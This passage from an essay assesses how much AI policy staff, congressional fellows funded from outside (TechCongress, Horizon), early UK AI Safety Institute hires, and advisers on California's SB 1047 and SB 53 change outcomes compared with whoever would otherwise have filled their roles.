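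Kao and Ji got a much larger estimate by asking instead how much staff contribute to differences in output between House offices. They followed about 15,000 staff from 2016 to 2022, including roughly 2,800 who changed offices. If an aide moves from office A to office B, and A then produces fewer bills while B produces more, the aide was probably responsible for some of A's output. Kao and Ji conclude that staff account for at least 40% of the difference in the number of bills between high- and low-output offices, but only 20 to 25% for bills that get out of committee or pass the House.

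The 40% is the effect of a whole team. The average office in Kao and Ji's data has 13 staff, so an equal share would be about 3% each. They also find that staff in the same office are highly substitutable for one another. Their method counts everything that follows an aide from job to job as part of the aide's effect, including help from lobbyists who supply ready-made bills.

Staff contribute little to the ideological gap between the parties, but they account for about 80% of the ideological differences between offices on less partisan issues. If AI safety is one of those issues, an adviser may have more freedom on it than on tax or abortion.

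Neither study compares an aide with the runner-up for the same job. LegBranch's *Losing staff can make you a less effective lawmaker* describes research on House members who lost staff in 1995, when the House abolished the shared organisations that employed those staff. This research comes closer to measuring the value of having a post at all (v1), the number needed for posts that would not exist without outside money.

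### Fellowships paid for from outside

A congressional fellow works in a politician's office or for a committee while somebody else pays the salary. TechCongress, a nonprofit that places technologists in Congress, started with two fellows in 2016. Its *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) counts 130 fellows so far, of whom 35, or 27%, went on to permanent jobs as congressional staff.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022, places people in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks for up to two years, with a focus on AI and biotechnology. Horizon's *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*, a job advert from early 2026, gives a total of more than 80 fellows. Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026) quotes a claim from Horizon's 2025 review that its programmes "made possible" the moves of over 150 people into technology policy. This is Horizon's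 own claim about its counterfactual impact, and some of the 150 would surely have entered the field without its help.

An individual fellow is much easier to replace than the programme. Suppose a fellow does 10 units of good in an office where a generalist would otherwise have covered AI and done 2. The programme has added 8 units. But if the fellow had declined, Horizon could have sent the next applicant, and if that person would have done 9 units, the fellow has added only 1. Horizon has plenty of applicants. Another advert, Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Program Director (Talent)*, mentions well over 1,000 applications for a single round. Even if that round placed 40 people, it accepted fewer than one in 25.

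Fellows may also take work from permanent staff. Markiewicz (2026), in *When Military Fellows Replace Hill Staff*, argues that the roughly 90 military officers who work in Congress each year do this. In an overworked office, he writes, whoever has time to produce a clean draft often decides what gets written. His article is an opinion piece about defence, but an office with a free AI specialist likewise has less reason to pay for one. A fellow who stays on as a permanent aide takes one of a House member's 18 permanent staff jobs, which might otherwise have gone to someone else.

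Fellowships could also create jobs for specialists, if offices that try one decide they need one. TechCongress aims for this. In TechCongress' *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress* (2021), its founder reported that Congress was hiring its alumni and that two senators had created a fellowship for technologists with the Defense Department on the same model. If TechCongress inspired posts that taxpayers now fund, counting only its own fellows understates its impact.

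For the one detailed evaluation, *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology* (2018), Shorr interviewed ten fellows and seven of their supervisors. The study explicitly did not set out to judge performance, and it does not test whether fellows change policy. Seven of the fellows had worked on letters to agencies or companies, six had prepared hearings, and only two had worked on bills. Supervisors valued the fellows most in meetings with lobbyists, where they could tell when a visitor's technical claims were nonsense. One fellow admitted that they had probably created more work at first than they saved.

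TechCongress makes bigger claims on its website, where it lists helping to organise the Senate hearing with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and "driving enactment" of a law against imports made with forced labour in Xinjiang. The Senate would very probably have held a hearing with Altman in 2023 whoever organised it. The claim about the law is harder to judge, and it too comes only from TechCongress, whose fellows did the work.

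### Do the fellowships give funders influence?

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group. Three senators who led work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for advanced AI, had a Horizon fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

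Tim Stretton, who works on congressional oversight at a watchdog group, called this a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Other critics worried more that the fellows would draw Congress's attention towards speculative catastrophes and away from bias, misinformation and loss of privacy.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship did not exist to pursue particular policies, did not select people for their views on long-term AI risk and did not send fellows to particular offices. But Politico found an August 2022 Open Philanthropy document saying the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. The document also said it valued ideological diversity. Senator Martin Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior staff, and Senator Todd Young's office said its fellow had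 little to do with AI policy. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was helping with his licensing plan.

Horizon's defence is hard to reconcile with its funder's best case. If Horizon ignores applicants' views, its fellows don't have unusual priorities, and most of their impact must come from knowing more about AI than a generalist does. If it selects people who worry about catastrophes, they may change policy more, but then the critics are right that a funder is gaining influence through them. The public evidence doesn't settle which is closer to the truth, and both sides have a reason to exaggerate how much a fellow matters.

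An office that turned down a Horizon fellow might have taken a fellow with a different backer instead. According to a news report reposted on belfry.rip, Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia substantially supported another group of AI fellows in Congress, run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Someone who distrusts those companies has a reason to value Horizon's fellows more. TechCongress tries to avoid this problem, and says that no funder provides more than 20% of its budget or has any say in placements.

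Staff who moved to the White House drew similar complaints. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Jason Matheny, a senior official under President Biden, recruited Ben Buchanan from a Georgetown University centre that Matheny had founded and that Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed it. Buchanan became one of the main architects of limits on exporting advanced chips to China. He says he followed all the ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

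Matheny later ran the think tank RAND. In October 2023 he told an internal meeting that its analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action", according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Matheny was describing the work of his own organisation, which Open Philanthropy funded, and "informed" does not show how much the analyses changed either policy. The Trump administration revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025 and later rescinded one of the chip rules, so whatever Matheny's and Buchanan's colleagues added to those two measures lasted only until the other party took office.

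### The first staff of the UK AI Safety Institute

In 2023 the British government set up the Frontier AI Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute that November. The taskforce's first progress report credits Nitarshan Rajkumar, an AI researcher whom the technology secretary had recruited, with having "materially influenced" many of the government's efforts, and adds, "We need more Nitarshans!" The account is first-hand, but it comes from colleagues who were also trying to recruit.

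The Taskforce reported that it had gathered researchers with over 50 years of combined experience at the frontier of AI, a tenfold increase in 11 weeks. The government must have started with about five years' worth, so people with this experience were scarce there. An ordinary civil servant could have filled Rajkumar's post, but probably could not have judged which researchers to hire.

The gain for AI safety as a whole was smaller. The new researchers had worked at Microsoft, DeepMind and three groups that already focused on safety (Redwood Research, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Center for AI Safety). In the formula, *a* is what they would have achieved in their old jobs. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, had led a team at DeepMind that worked on keeping advanced AI under human control. In *Why I joined AISI*, he says he moved partly because coordination is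 important and under-resourced.

Other people could have done some of the AI Security Institute's work. *Our fourth progress report*, which the institute published in May 2024, lists tests of public models for dangerous skills in hacking, chemistry and biology, and Inspect, free software for running such tests. METR, one of the Taskforce's first partners, could probably have built something similar. But the report also describes a scientific review of AI risks involving 30 countries. A nonprofit would have struggled to bring their governments together, so being inside a government mattered at least as much for that work as being a good researcher.

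Britain might have set up an institute even without its early staff. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, wanted a prominent role for the country and was about to host the first global AI safety summit. The US announced its own institute within days of Britain's. This suggests the idea was popular, although both governments were preparing for the same summit, so they did not reach it independently.

A delay could have mattered more here than in research. A year later, Sunak would have been out of office, and we don't know whether the Labour government that replaced him in July 2024 would have started an institute from scratch. Labour kept the one it inherited, but in February 2025 renamed it the AI Security Institute and narrowed its focus to threats such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. The early staff had built tests for those threats, so most of their work survived the change. *Our First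 Year* gives a favourable account of the institute's early work, but Ilott and Leung, who wrote it, were the institute's director and chief technology officer.

### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required their developers to write and follow safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and it would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. The advocacy groups Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice sponsored the bill, which in California means they helped to draft and promote it. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how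 people used them.

Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and in June 2025 they recommended more transparency, reporting of incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener built these ideas into SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after his veto. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, but omits the vetoed bill's broader liability for harm.

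Bills carry the names of legislators, not of the people who draft them, so outsiders have to rely largely on Wiener and the sponsors to learn who contributed what. Wiener looks hard to replace, because few politicians in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, would have brought the idea back after a veto. His advisers seem easier to replace, because the sponsors could have hired other lawyers. But few lawyers understood both AI and the California legislature, and money for lobbying is scarcer than money for research.

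Some law of this kind would probably have passed somewhere. New York's legislature approved its own bill on advanced AI, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, before Newsom signed SB 53. The RAISE Act isn't independent evidence, though, because New York's legislators could learn from the fight over SB 1047. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies had already promised to publish safety frameworks. For them, SB 53 mainly turned a voluntary promise into a legal duty. That is worth less than introducing the practice, but it could matter a great deal if competition gave them a reason to break the promise.

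A veto also doesn't mean that the work on SB 1047 was wasted. Suppose a bill would do 100 units of good a year for ten years, and an adviser raises its chance of becoming law from 50% to 52%. The adviser's expected impact is 20 units, whether or not the governor signs. If the federal government is likely to override the law after three years, the expected impact falls to 6 units.

That is a real possibility for SB 53. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, but in December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. When a new party takes power, it can replace staff as well as repeal laws. In Congress, the majority hires most committee staff, and Lenhart reports that the Democrats expect to take over the House in January 2027. If they do, they will replace many of the Republicans' AI specialists, however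 good those specialists are at the work.

A lack of expertise doesn't always stop an office from acting on AI. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican in the House, introduced a bill in June 2026 that would make AI companies report dangerous capabilities and security breaches. In July he co-sponsored another that would require them to be able to shut their models down. Irwin reports that Moran did both before advertising for an aide to work only on AI. A specialist might improve his next bill, but would probably add more in the office of a member who has not yet taken an interest in AI, if that member would listen.
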